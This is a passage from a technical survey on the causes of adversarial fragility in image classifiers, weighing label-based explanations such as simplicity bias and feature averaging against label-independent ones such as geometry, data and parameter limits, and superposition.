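A label that picks one of 1,000 categories carries at most $\log_2 1000 \approx 10$ bits, while the photograph it belongs to takes up 150,528 bytes, or about 1.2 million bits. ImageNet has about 1.3 million training photographs, so their labels hold at most about 13 million bits in total. A ResNet-50 has 25.6 million weights, so the labels supply at most about half a bit per weight.

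The argument that a network should therefore learn mostly from its inputs has a long history. Hinton's lecture slides *How to do backpropagation in a brain* describe training a network one layer at a time. The first layer learns features from which it can reconstruct the pixels, the next learns to reconstruct the first layer's features, and so on, all without labels. The researcher then adds classification units and adjusts the whole network on labels. This beat ordinary training on handwritten digits in 2006. Hinton's explanation is that most of the information in the final weights comes from modelling the inputs, so training on labels only has to modify existing features slightly.

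The slides also note that people have about $10^{14}$ synapses and live for about $10^9$ seconds, which is 100,000 synapses per second of life. A teacher's labels could not determine nearly that many. Hinton used these figures to argue for noisy neurons, but they apply equally well to labels.

This argument was about accuracy when labels are scarce, not adversarial perturbations. The count of bits shows that many different networks fit the same labels, so something other than the labels must determine which one training produces, but it doesn't show that this network will be brittle. Adversarial training produces much more robust networks from the same labels. It adds the assumption that every image within the perturbation budget has the same label as the original.

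Labels can also be wrong, and learning without labels avoids this problem. Nakkiran found that a network became fragile once it had fitted wrong labels, and *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) reports the same for noisy copies of two handwritten digits. At some label error rates, mistakes on ordinary test images stayed near zero while mistakes under attack rose sharply, because an attacker only had to move an image towards a mislabelled neighbour.

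Adversarial training seems to prevent much of this memorisation. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the researchers gave 15% of the training images random labels. An ordinary network fitted all of them, while an adversarially trained network misclassified 997 training images, 994 of which had random labels.

### Simplicity bias

If more than one feature predicts the labels, gradient descent may learn whichever is simplest. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, give the example of telling white swans from bears. A simple rule based on colour works except on polar bears, while shape works almost always but needs a complicated rule. They measure a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as accurately as that feature allows.

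Their main artificial dataset has 50 features, each of which predicts the label perfectly. One feature is easy: its values lie between 0.1 and 1 for one class and between −1 and −0.1 for the other, so a single threshold separates the classes. In each of the other 49, the classes alternate across five bands, so separating them takes four thresholds.

To find out which features a trained network used, Shah and colleagues shuffled a feature's values among the test examples, which removes its link to the label. Shuffling the easy feature reduced the networks' performance to chance. Shuffling all the others had no effect on the predictions and barely any on the scores. This held for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, even with 249 hard features and one easy one. When the easy feature was removed, the same networks learned the hard ones and reached 100% accuracy from the same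 number of examples.

The researchers also stacked pictures so that one class had a handwritten 0 above a car and the other had a handwritten 1 above a truck. Four standard image networks, including ResNet-50, relied only on the digit. Swapping the vehicles had no effect, although one of these networks distinguished cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the vehicles alone.

This bias makes a network fragile because an attacker has only one feature to overcome. An attacker would have to change a good share of the features to fool a classifier that averaged over all $d$ of them, and the $\ell_2$ size of that change grows with $\sqrt{d}$. A network that uses only the easy feature fails under a change of fixed size, however many other features the data has. Shah and colleagues confirmed this with universal perturbations, each of which works on many inputs. On the stacked pictures,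 99.3% of such a perturbation's budget went to the digit. On the artificial data, networks of different designs had nearly the same universal perturbation, which could help explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks.

The bias can also reduce clean accuracy. When the simple feature predicted the label 95% of the time and every complex feature predicted it all the time, networks still relied on the simple one and scored about 95%. Adversarial training on the artificial data helped somewhat by making networks combine several simple features, but they still didn't use the complex ones.

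These datasets separate easy and hard features sharply, and photographs may not. Shah and colleagues offer the wider claim as a conjecture. All their experiments use class labels, so they cannot show whether labels are the cause. An objective without labels could also have an easy solution, but a binary label is especially easy to fit because one good threshold can predict it perfectly.

### Gradient starvation

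The shape of the loss helps to explain why a network stops at the easy feature. For two classes, let $m$ be the network's score for the correct class minus its score for the other. The usual loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, and the strength with which an example pulls on the weights is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}$$

This is 0.5 at $m=0$ and 0.0067 at $m=5$. Once an easy feature has raised an example's lead to 5, the example contributes about 75 times less to learning every other feature. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation, describing the case where frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones.

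*Gradient Starvation* (2020) demonstrates this with points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the two classes, a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. Shifting the points slightly opened a narrow gap between the classes, and the network then used only the horizontal coordinate. Its boundary ran very close to the data even though its loss was nearly zero. Longer training, a different optimiser and common regularisation methods such as dropout (switching off random units during training) did not restore the curved boundary.

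The paper also proves a version of this for very wide networks, whose outputs are almost linear in their weights. With two classes and two features that occur partly in the same examples, making the stronger feature stronger reduces the network's final response to the weaker one. The proposed remedy, spectral decoupling, replaces the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large scores:

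$$\sum_i \log\left(1+e^{-y_i \hat y_i}\right) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i \hat y_i^2$$

Here $\hat y_i$ is the network's score for example $i$, $y_i = \pm 1$ is the label and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. The penalty keeps the easy feature from pushing scores so high that the network stops learning the other features. On the two-dimensional data, it restored the curved boundary and increased the margin.

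Spectral decoupling keeps the labels and changes only the penalty, so starvation comes mainly from the loss and gradient descent. Starvation can also occur in self-supervised methods that use cross-entropy to pick the matching view of an image from many candidates, if an easy cue is enough to find the match. Labels contribute to the extent that they are easy to predict from one cue. Reconstructing every pixel from one cue is much harder.

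Starvation does not always favour brittle features, either. In the earlier example with a wide and a narrow input, gradient descent from zero weights would at first favour the wide, robust input by 10 to 1, because its class means are ten times further apart. The narrow input comes to dominate only because the wide one misclassifies 16% of examples, and those examples keep changing the weights. If the wide input had separated the classes fully, starvation would have favoured the robust feature.

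### Shortcuts and faint textures

Simplicity bias can produce both shortcuts and vulnerability to small perturbations, so the two are easy to confuse. In the stacked pictures, the digit would be a shortcut if the task were really to recognise vehicles, and it is also the part that an attacker changes. But shortcuts can cause errors without an attacker. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) describes networks that classify the same object differently in different surroundings because they rely on the background, and *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) discusses the problem in language and fairness as well as vision.

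A few possible cues for "cow" show how the two properties come apart:

| Cue | Predicts the label in new places | Survives an $\ell_\infty$ change of 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Shape of the animal | Yes | Yes |
| Large area of grass | No | Yes |
| Faint texture of the coat | Yes | No |
| Faint pattern left by one camera | No | No |

Suppose grass and sand differ by 40 steps in their average green value, on the scale from 0 to 255. A threshold halfway between them is 20 steps from each, so an attacker who can change each pixel value by at most 8 steps cannot move the average across it. The grass cue is therefore adversarially robust, but it fails when a cow stands on a beach. Now suppose the cow's coat has a real but faint pattern of light and dark spots, 4 steps above and below the coat's average. This pattern may identify cows everywhere, but the same attacker can turn every light spot into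 a dark one. Real networks mix these cases. For example, a network that detected grass by its finest detail would be using a shortcut that was also brittle.

The good results of generative classifiers on shortcuts therefore don't show that they resist adversarial perturbations.

### Feature averaging

A more specific mechanism arises when one label covers several different kinds of input. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) prove in *Feature Averaging* that gradient descent can then merge the features of these kinds into one, and that the merged feature is much easier to attack than the separate ones.

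The data come in $k$ clusters. Each cluster has a centre $\mu_j$ in $d$-dimensional space. The centres are at right angles to each other and all have length $\sqrt{d}$. A data point is a centre plus random noise of variance 1 in every direction. The clusters are split roughly evenly between two classes, and the training labels give only the class. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output the weighted sum of their inputs if it is positive and zero otherwise. Half of the units count towards the positive class and half towards the negative. Gradient descent on the usual loss trains the units' incoming weights.

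The theorem says that after enough steps, with high probability, the network classifies nearly all new points correctly, and the weights of every positive unit are close to

$$\lambda \sum_{j \in J_+} \frac{\mu_j}{\|\mu_j\|^2}$$

where $J_+$ is the set of positive clusters and $\lambda$ is a common factor. The negative units do the same with the negative clusters. At an $\ell_2$ budget of order $\sqrt{d/k}$, robust accuracy is nearly zero, although another network of the same kind would withstand perturbations of order $\sqrt{d}$.

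The proof relies on very small starting weights. After one step, every positive unit responds to every positive training point. From then on, each step adds a small multiple of every positive point to the weights of all these units. The network fits these points about equally well throughout training, so every cluster contributes nearly the same amount. The correct output is the same for all of these clusters, so fitting the labels doesn't require treating them differently.

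A small case without noise shows why the sum is fragile. Take $k=100$ centres of length $R=10$, with 50 in each class. Write $S_+$ for the sum of the positive centres and $S_-$ for the sum of the negative ones. The averaging network predicts the positive class if $\langle S_+, x\rangle$ is larger than $\langle S_-, x\rangle$. At a positive centre, the first product is $R^2 = 100$ and the second is 0. The attacker moves the point a distance $t$ in the direction of $S_- - S_+$, a vector of length $R\sqrt{k} = 100$. This lowers the first product by $50t$ and raises the second by $50t$, so the prediction flips when

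$$t > \frac{R}{\sqrt{k}} = 1$$

Such a perturbation moves the point only 0.1 towards each of the 50 wrong centres and 0.1 away from each of the 50 right ones. The sums add up these tiny changes, just as the linear score in the first section did. A rule that picks the nearest centre does not add them up. Two centres are $R\sqrt{2}$ apart, so the attacker has to cover half that distance to change the prediction:

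$$\frac{R\sqrt{2}}{2} = \frac{R}{\sqrt{2}} \approx 7.1$$

The theorem's assumptions are strict. The dimension $d$ must be at least of order $k^{10}$, the number of training points must be at least of order $k^7$, and the learning rate and starting weights must be very small. Li, Pan and colleagues say these conditions may not be the tightest possible. Two earlier papers prove related results under different assumptions. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) proves that two-layer ReLU networks tend towards fragile solutions even when robust ones exist, but the proof covers only perturbations of the training points. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) proves that, for clustered data, such networks also classify new points well. Both papers describe the limit of training, while the 2024 theorem describes the weights after a finite number of steps.

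Experiments with 10 clusters in 3,072 dimensions, far outside the theorem's conditions, still produced averaging. Averaging persisted when the number of training points rose from 1,000 to 50,000, and when the centres were slightly less than perpendicular or had unequal lengths. But it depended on a small learning rate and small starting weights. Practical training often uses larger values, so the theorem may not describe it well.

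To look for averaging on photographs, the researchers divided CIFAR-10's ten classes into two groups of five. They took a ResNet-18 already trained on CIFAR-10, replaced its last layer with a small two-layer network, and trained only that network to predict which group an image belonged to. The new network's weights aligned about equally with the average representations of all five classes in a group. This shows averaging in a network trained on top of a good encoder, but it doesn't show whether encoders average features in their own layers.

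### Finer labels

If merging happens because one label covers many clusters, labelling each cluster separately should prevent it, and Li, Pan and colleagues prove that it does in their setting. They train a network to predict each input's cluster, then build a binary classifier by summing the probabilities of the positive clusters and subtracting those of the negative ones. Each unit's weights align with a single cluster centre, and the classifier withstands perturbations of order $\sqrt{d}$, which is the best possible up to a constant factor.

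Finer labels do not guarantee a robust network. The researchers construct another network that names every cluster correctly but mixes the sum of its class's centres into each unit, and it fails under perturbations of order $\sqrt{d/k}$, as the averaging network does. Gradient descent happens to avoid that network and separates the features when trained on fine labels, though it merges them when trained on coarse ones. Robustness here therefore depends on both the labels and the training procedure.

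On the artificial data, training with the finer labels gave slightly more robustness than adversarial training with the two-way labels, although adversarial training also separated the features to some extent. The researchers then trained ResNet-18 networks from scratch on real images. The two-way task was to tell odd digits from even ones for MNIST, and to tell apart the same two groups of five classes for CIFAR-10. Networks trained on all ten labels had higher robust accuracy on the two-way task than those trained on two labels, at a range of $\ell_2$ budgets.

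An earlier test used CIFAR-100, whose 100 fine classes are grouped into 20 broad ones. *How benign is benign overfitting?* compares a ResNet-50 trained on the broad labels with one trained on the fine labels, with the latter's scores then summed within each broad class. It reports that the model trained on fine labels made fewer errors under attack at every attack budget.

Both tests on photographs used only PGD, which cannot rule out gradient masking. The benefit is also limited. The "finer" CIFAR-10 networks are ordinary ten-class classifiers. Ilyas and colleagues tested a classifier of this kind, and its accuracy on the ten-way task fell to 0.0% at an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5. So very coarse labels may make a network more fragile than it needs to be, but training on ten labels instead of two still leaves it far from robust.

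Fine labels don't always improve clean accuracy either. *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training* (2025) compares them with coarse labels on two broad classes, each with four subclasses. Fine labels gave better accuracy when the dataset was small or the network was large, and coarse labels did better in the opposite cases.

This mechanism is the most direct support for premise 2, because changing only the labels changes which features the network learns. But it is an argument against coarse labels in particular, and the remedy is still to train end to end, with more detailed supervision.

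### Labels for the parts of objects

People can also give a network more detailed supervision by marking the parts of each object, such as a bird's head, torso and wings. *Recognizing Object by Components with Human Prior Knowledge Enhances Adversarial Robustness* (2022) describes ROCK, a system that learns from such labels. A network labels each cell of a 28 by 28 grid as a part or as background. ROCK then uses fixed rules to check which parts touch, for example whether a bird's head joins its torso, and picks the category whose rules fit best.

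The researchers tested ROCK without adversarial training on two datasets, one with 10 categories and one with 125. They also removed its components one at a time. The table gives accuracy under 40 steps of PGD:

| Training and decision rule | 10 categories, $\epsilon = 1/255$ | 125 categories, $\epsilon = 0.5/255$ |
|---|---|---|
| Same network, category labels only | 5.4% | 23.1% |
| Labels outlining whole objects | 14.4% | 24.9% |
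| Part labels, no rules | 19.4% | 27.9% |
| Part labels and rules (ROCK) | 28.2% | 31.3% |

Part labels helped in both cases, but on the smaller dataset more of the gain came from outlining objects at all and from the rules. AutoAttack lowered ROCK's two scores to 23.3% and 28.7%, compared with 3.9% and 22.2% for the network trained on category labels. At 2/255, still only a quarter of the usual perturbation limit, ROCK's accuracy on the 10 categories was 5.7%.

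These figures may also be too high, because the rules have no useful gradient. The ROCK researchers designed five adaptive attacks to get round this, but Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), two of whom had worked on ROCK, warn in *PartImageNet++ Dataset* that the system's robustness may still be overestimated.

The result helps test the argument from information. A 28 by 28 grid with each cell labelled as one of 37 parts or background can carry up to about 4,100 bits per image, compared with 3.3 bits for a label from 10 categories. Neighbouring cells usually match, so the true figure is much lower, but still far more than a category label provides. The extra information made the network somewhat more robust, but it was still easy to fool.

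Sitawarin, Pongmala and colleagues combined part labels with adversarial training in *Part-Based Models Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2022). Their system also marks parts first, but it replaces the fixed rules with a tiny neural network, so gradients can pass through the whole system. They tested it with AutoAttack at 8/255 on photographs in 11 broad categories, and trained the same system without part labels for comparison.

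| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 74.7% | 37.7% |
| Part system, trained without part labels | 78.1% | 39.9% |
| Part system, trained with part labels | 86.5% | 39.2% |

The part labels raised clean accuracy by 8.4 points but did not raise robust accuracy. Sitawarin and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the labels, which is true only of clean accuracy. Extra clean accuracy can still help robustness, because TRADES, a form of adversarial training, lets researchers trade one kind of accuracy for the other. Sitawarin and colleagues used TRADES to compare models with about 90% clean accuracy, and the part system had 24.1% robust accuracy while ResNet-50 had 7.7%. This comparison does not separate the effect of the labels from that of the design.

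The largest test covers all 1,000 ImageNet categories. Fifty annotators spent about 8,000 hours marking parts, and the resulting dataset has 100 labelled images per category. Li, Liu and colleagues trained a network on these images and used it to label the rest. They then adversarially trained a ResNet-50 with extra layers that predicted the parts, and removed those layers before testing. Training with the part labels raised robust accuracy from 38.1% to 39.1% under AutoAttack at 4/255, and from 21.6% to 24.3% against $\ell_2$ perturbations, which were not used to train either network.

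Part labels also help when backgrounds or textures change. Sitawarin and colleagues' system, trained without adversarial training, correctly classified 65.1% of objects pasted onto backgrounds from other categories, compared with 58.6% for ResNet-50. On images with altered textures, it scored 45.7%, compared with 40.6% for ResNet-50. Marking an object's boundary directly shows a network which pixels to disregard, but an attacker can still perturb the object's own pixels.

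## Explanations that do not blame the training objective

Premise 2 is that labels cause brittle features. But if networks are fragile for reasons common to every kind of training, replacing the labels will not make them much more robust. Researchers have looked for such reasons in random weights, high-dimensional geometry, shortages of data or parameters, the pursuit of accuracy, and the way networks store features. These explanations lead to different predictions about training without labels, and a few are encouraging.

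### Networks that have never seen a label

Untrained networks already have adversarial examples. Their weights are random, so the weighted sum from the first section grows only with $\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ inputs, while the attacker's shift grows with $n$. If the inputs are about 1 in size, changing each by about $1/\sqrt{n}$ is enough to flip the sum's sign. That is 1.8% of the typical input size for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 inputs, and 0.3% for a photograph with 150,528.

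Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, prove that one step along the gradient is enough to change the sign of the output of a random network with one hidden layer. For an input with $d$ dimensions, the step is about $1/\sqrt{d}$ times as long as the input. *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports attacks on untrained networks of several designs. In the fully connected ones, the relative size of the smallest successful perturbation also shrank as $1/\sqrt{d}$.

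Labels cannot have caused the fragility of an untrained network. But that fragility explains the fragility of a trained network only if training leaves it in place, and adversarial training turns equally random starting weights into a fairly robust network. *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (2022) proves that networks stay fragile in the "lazy" regime, where the weights barely move from their starting values, whatever the training algorithm. The proof does not cover networks that learn new features, because their weights move further.

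The labels also affect how fragile a trained network is. *Multi-attacks* (2023) compares two ResNet-50 networks trained on CIFAR-10, one with the real labels and one with randomly permuted labels. It tests them with single perturbations that each push many images towards chosen classes at once. The network trained on permuted labels was easier to attack at a given perturbation size.

A network trained without labels usually starts from random weights too. If this explanation is right, that network will also be fragile unless its training removes the initial weakness.

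### High-dimensional geometry

Other researchers argue that any classifier with a few errors must have errors close to almost every input. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied this with two spheres that share a centre and have radii of 1 and 1.3. The task is to tell which sphere a point lies on. In 500 dimensions, a network with two hidden layers made no errors on 20 million random test points, but PGD, moving only along the inner sphere, found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

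On a sphere of radius 1 in $n$ dimensions, each coordinate of a random point has a standard deviation of only $1/\sqrt{n}$, so nearly all points lie close to any given equator. The errors are hardest to reach if they all sit in one cap around a pole. But a cap that covers 1% of the sphere comes within $2.33/\sqrt{n}$ of the equator, so most points are near its edge. In general, a classifier with accuracy $p$ has an average distance to the nearest error of at most about

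$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the number of standard deviations below which a fraction $p$ of a normal distribution lies. With 99% accuracy in 500 dimensions, this is 0.10. Doubling the distance would require an error rate of about 1 in 600,000. The networks that Gilmer and colleagues trained, in three designs, all came close to the limit.

The training objective did some harm even here. The researchers started one network with weights that classified every point correctly, then trained it further. Its average loss fell, but after 1,000 steps it had adversarial examples.

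Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, prove a similar result for images, treated as points in a cube with sides from 0 to 1. Consider a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube. For a random image of this class, the probability that the classifier either gets it wrong or has an adversarial example within an $\ell_2$ distance of $\epsilon$ is at least

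$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\epsilon^2}}{2\pi\epsilon}$$

where $U$ is the highest probability density of the class. If the class is pure noise, spread evenly over the cube, $U$ is 1, and the formula covers more than 99.9% of its images at $\epsilon = 1$. Now suppose that the class fills only a smaller cube with sides half as long. With 3,072 inputs, $U$ is $2^{3072}$, and the formula guarantees nothing until $\epsilon$ reaches about 18. A change of 8/255 to every input has an $\ell_2$ length of only 1.7.

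So the theorem depends on how widely images of a class spread, which nobody knows for photographs. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) argues that a robust classifier is possible when data are concentrated in small regions. Gilmer and colleagues also found that an ordinary network on MNIST was about a fifth as robust as geometry alone would have allowed. The network had 0.7% errors and an average $\ell_2$ distance of 1.3, while a set of errors they constructed to cover 1% of the digits lay at an average distance of 6.59.

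To change the dimension of images without changing their content, Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. They prove that the best achievable robustness grows in proportion to the $\ell_2$ size of the images, so the larger digits are no harder to classify robustly. Ordinary networks were still far more fragile on the larger digits, but adversarially trained networks were not, and the researchers attribute the difference to the training process. They also compared digits of 56 by 56 pixels with CIFAR-10 images, which have nearly as many input values and the same number of classes. CIFAR-10 networks were much easier to attack even after adversarial training, perhaps because classifiers can achieve less robustness on complex images.

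Human vision looks like a counterexample to any claim that accurate classifiers must be fragile. The theorems apply to every way of dividing images into classes, including a person's, yet people still recognise images after perturbations that fool networks. The comparison is partly circular, because human judgement defines the correct label. We also cannot compute gradients through a person's visual system to find the worst perturbation. Still, the comparison suggests that geometry does not make the particular errors of networks unavoidable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that the sphere theorem alone probably does not explain practical adversarial examples.

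These theorems do not depend on how the classifier was trained. If geometry were the whole explanation, replacing end-to-end training on labels would improve robustness only by reducing ordinary errors.

### Too few examples

A robust classifier may also need more data than an accurate one. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves this for two Gaussian classes in $d$ dimensions. Each coordinate has a mean of about +1 or −1, depending on the class, and noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, which is a small constant times $d^{1/4}$. One labelled example is enough for 99% accuracy if the classifier uses that example, multiplied by its label, as its weights. On a new point, the signal adds up across the coordinates to a score of about $d$, while the noise mostly cancels.

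An attacker can exploit the noise in the weights, though. After averaging $N$ examples, each weight still contains noise of about $\sigma/\sqrt{N}$. By matching the sign of every weight, an attacker who changes each input by $\epsilon$ can shift the score by about $\epsilon d\sigma/\sqrt{N}$. Keeping this below $d$ requires, apart from constant factors,

$$N > \epsilon^2\sigma^2 \approx \epsilon^2\sqrt{d}$$

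At a fixed $\epsilon$, training on images with four times as many inputs therefore requires twice as many examples. Schmidt and colleagues prove that no learning algorithm can improve on this by more than a logarithmic factor. They also found that an adversarially trained network correctly classified all of its CIFAR-10 training images under attack, but only 47% of the test images.

The result depends on the kind of data. If every input is either +1 or −1, rounding each one to the nearer value removes a small perturbation, so a robust classifier needs no more data than an ordinary one. MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, which may be why networks achieve much higher robust accuracy on digits than on photographs.

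This theory explains overfitting in adversarial training better than it explains the failure of ordinary training. With unlimited data from the Gaussian model, ordinary training would learn the true means and become robust without training on attacks. In the two-Gaussian example from Ilyas and colleagues, by contrast, the most accurate classifier is fragile however much data there is. Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) also prove in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* that more data can widen the difference in clean accuracy between standard and adversarially trained models.

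This explanation gives some reason for optimism about training without labels. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) splits the robust error into ordinary mistakes and predictions that change under attack. Measuring the second part needs no labels, so unlabelled images can help to reduce it. The paper's version of adversarial training, with extra unlabelled images, improved robust accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The benefit comes from having more images and training explicitly for stability, so it doesn't suggest that removing labels alone would help.

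### Too few parameters

A network may also be too small to fit its training data smoothly. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove a lower limit on the Lipschitz constant of a model with $p$ parameters, meaning the most its output can change per unit of $\ell_2$ change in its input. If the model fits $n$ noisy examples in $d$ dimensions more closely than the noise in the labels should allow, then, leaving out logarithms and a factor for how closely it fits,

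$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \gtrsim \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

The proof starts with a single smooth function, chosen before seeing the data. In high dimension, such a function is nearly constant on almost all inputs, so it is very unlikely to match random labels of both kinds. If its Lipschitz constant is $L$, the probability that it fits all $n$ examples is at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A model with $p$ parameters can represent roughly $e^p$ distinguishable functions. One of them is likely to fit only if $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$, which rearranges to the formula above.

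A fit with a Lipschitz constant of about 1 therefore needs around $nd$ parameters. For CIFAR-10, that is

$$50{,}000 \times 3{,}072 \approx 154 \text{ million}$$

A ResNet-50 has about 25 million parameters, so by the formula, the minimum Lipschitz constant is higher by a factor of about $\sqrt{154/25} \approx 2.5$. Such a modest factor seems unlikely to explain a robust accuracy of zero by itself.

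The true requirement may also be much lower. Images do not vary freely in all 3,072 directions, and Bubeck and Sellke hope that the law holds with a smaller effective dimension in place of $d$. If that dimension were 40 for CIFAR-10, the requirement would be 2 million parameters, which ordinary networks already meet. For ImageNet, they suggest that robust models need 10 to 100 billion parameters, but this assumes an effective dimension between roughly 700 and 7,000. They also cite an estimate that the effective dimension is about 40, which would give 560 million parameters, within the range of the robust networks of the time. They call the comparison highly speculative.

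The theorem's three main assumptions are noisy labels, weights that are not extremely large, and isoperimetry, which means that every smooth function stays close to its average on the inputs. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) explains why the proof depends on isoperimetry and extends the argument from regression to classifiers. The law gives only a necessary condition for robustness, so a large network can still be fragile.

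The law applies only to models that fit the noise in their labels. An encoder trained without labels, with a small head on top, might not fit that noise, in which case the law would not apply. But Bubeck and Sellke point out that stopping ordinary training early has the same effect, and that approach still trains the model on labels.

### Accuracy at the expense of robustness

On some data, a highly accurate classifier cannot be robust. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) prove this in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* for a task with labels $y = \pm 1$. One input equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. Each of $d$ further inputs has mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation 1, where $\eta = 3/\sqrt{d}$. Any one of these further inputs is almost useless for predicting the label, but the sign of their average matches it more than 99% of the time.

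An attacker who can change each input by $2\eta$ turns every mean from $\eta y$ into $-\eta y$, and the average is then wrong more than 99% of the time. With 3,072 weak inputs, $2\eta$ is about 0.11, far too little to change the sign of the strong input. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with clean accuracy $1-\delta$ has robust accuracy of at most $19\delta$ on this task:

| Clean accuracy | Highest possible robust accuracy |
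|---|---|
| 99% | 19% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 95% | 95% |

Unlimited data would not help, because the conflict between clean and robust accuracy is in the data distribution. But the outcome depends on the loss. Tsipras and colleagues prove that a linear classifier trained on the ordinary loss reaches more than 99% clean accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy. Training it on the worst-case loss, with the same labels, gives 95% for both.

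Experiments show a similar pattern. Adversarial training improved clean accuracy on MNIST when there were few training examples, but reduced it on the full dataset. When researchers restricted a linear MNIST classifier to inputs that correlated well with the label, it became fairly robust without adversarial training. Adding less correlated inputs raised its accuracy and lowered its robustness. This supports choosing features first and then training a classifier on them.

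The main doubt is whether photographs resemble this task, since people seem to be both accurate and robust. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people do worse than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because networks use brittle features that people ignore. They also accept that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier may exist for real images, though even then current networks could depend on brittle features for part of their accuracy.

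If the trade-off holds for photographs, learning robust features without labels will also reduce clean accuracy. A method that matched a standard network's clean accuracy and withstood strong attacks would be good evidence against the trade-off.

### Features that share dimensions

The last explanation concerns how a network stores its features. A layer can represent more features than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the layer's space, but 20 dimensions have room for only 20 directions at right angles, so 100 features have to overlap. If feature $i$ has strength $a_i$ and a direction $v_i$ of length 1, the layer's state is $h = \sum_i a_i v_i$, and reading off feature $j$ gives

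$$v_j^\top h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\, v_j^\top v_i$$

The sum on the right is interference from the other features. It is usually small because few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many of them slightly. This differs from feature averaging, in which a network merges several features into one.

If 100 features share 20 dimensions as evenly as possible, the squared overlaps of one feature with the other 99 add up to 4. An attacker who can change the strengths by an $\ell_2$ distance of $\epsilon$ can then shift one reading by $\sqrt{1+4}\,\epsilon \approx 2.2\epsilon$. Without overlap, the shift would be at most $\epsilon$.

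*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) first reported that vulnerability rises with the number of features stored per dimension. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the link in both directions. They trained small networks to reconstruct 100 input features from 20 hidden units. When each feature was made rarer, the networks stored more features and became more vulnerable. When the networks were trained adversarially, they stored fewer features. The first test is less direct than the second because making features rarer changes the data as well as the superposition.

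*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* investigates the second result, again with 100 features and 20 hidden units. It tests four levels of sparsity at which adversarially trained networks drop more features than standard ones. To identify the dropped features, it uses data with 30 strong features, scaled by 6.0, and 70 weak ones, scaled by 0.2, which count as non-robust. At all four levels, the adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features. The standard network dropped none at the two highest levels. The paper proposes that adversarial training removes non-robust features, so fewer features remain and they overlap less.

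These experiments show that adversarial training reduces superposition, but not that superposition causes vulnerability. The labels "robust" and "non-robust" also somewhat favor the theory. An active weak feature has a value of at most 0.2, while the attack budget, a tenth of the average input length, is about 1 in this setup. The attacker can therefore overwrite a weak feature completely, so any network trained under such an attack would benefit from ignoring that feature, with or without superposition.

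Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) found evidence in the other direction in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. They trained small classifiers with fewer hidden dimensions than classes and predicted the best attack from the overlaps between class directions. PGD's perturbations closely matched the prediction, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cautions that the formula for the best attack does not by itself show that superposition is the source of the vulnerability. The formula holds for any linear network, whether or not its features overlap.

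Evidence from image networks is mixed. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which try to break a layer's activity into separate features, and found that these reconstructed adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks more accurately than standard ones. They take this as a sign of less superposition, but they could not change superposition directly to test its effect on robustness. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) estimated the number of features from how evenly activity is spread across a sparse autoencoder's units. Adversarial training reduced this number by up to 60% on ten-class tasks but increased it by up to 100% on two-class tasks. In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it fell by up to half in early layers and rose up to fourfold in late ones. Wider networks were more likely to gain features. So a network can become more robust while storing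 more features, which contradicts the simple version of the theory.

If superposition causes much of the vulnerability, training without labels could increase it. An objective that rewards a network for representing everything in an image, rather than only what separates a few classes, gives it more features to store in the same number of dimensions. A wider network might avoid the extra interference, but storing that many features would require the extra width whether or not the network learned them from labels.

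## Self-supervised learning: features learned without labels

If labels cause brittle features, an encoder trained without them should be harder to fool. Self-supervised learning trains such an encoder on unlabelled images by predicting one part or view of an image from another. Researchers test this idea by comparing a linear probe on the encoder with a network trained end to end on labels. Some comparisons favour the self-supervised encoder and others favour the network trained on labels, largely because the attacks used to test them differ so much in strength.

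### How an encoder learns without labels

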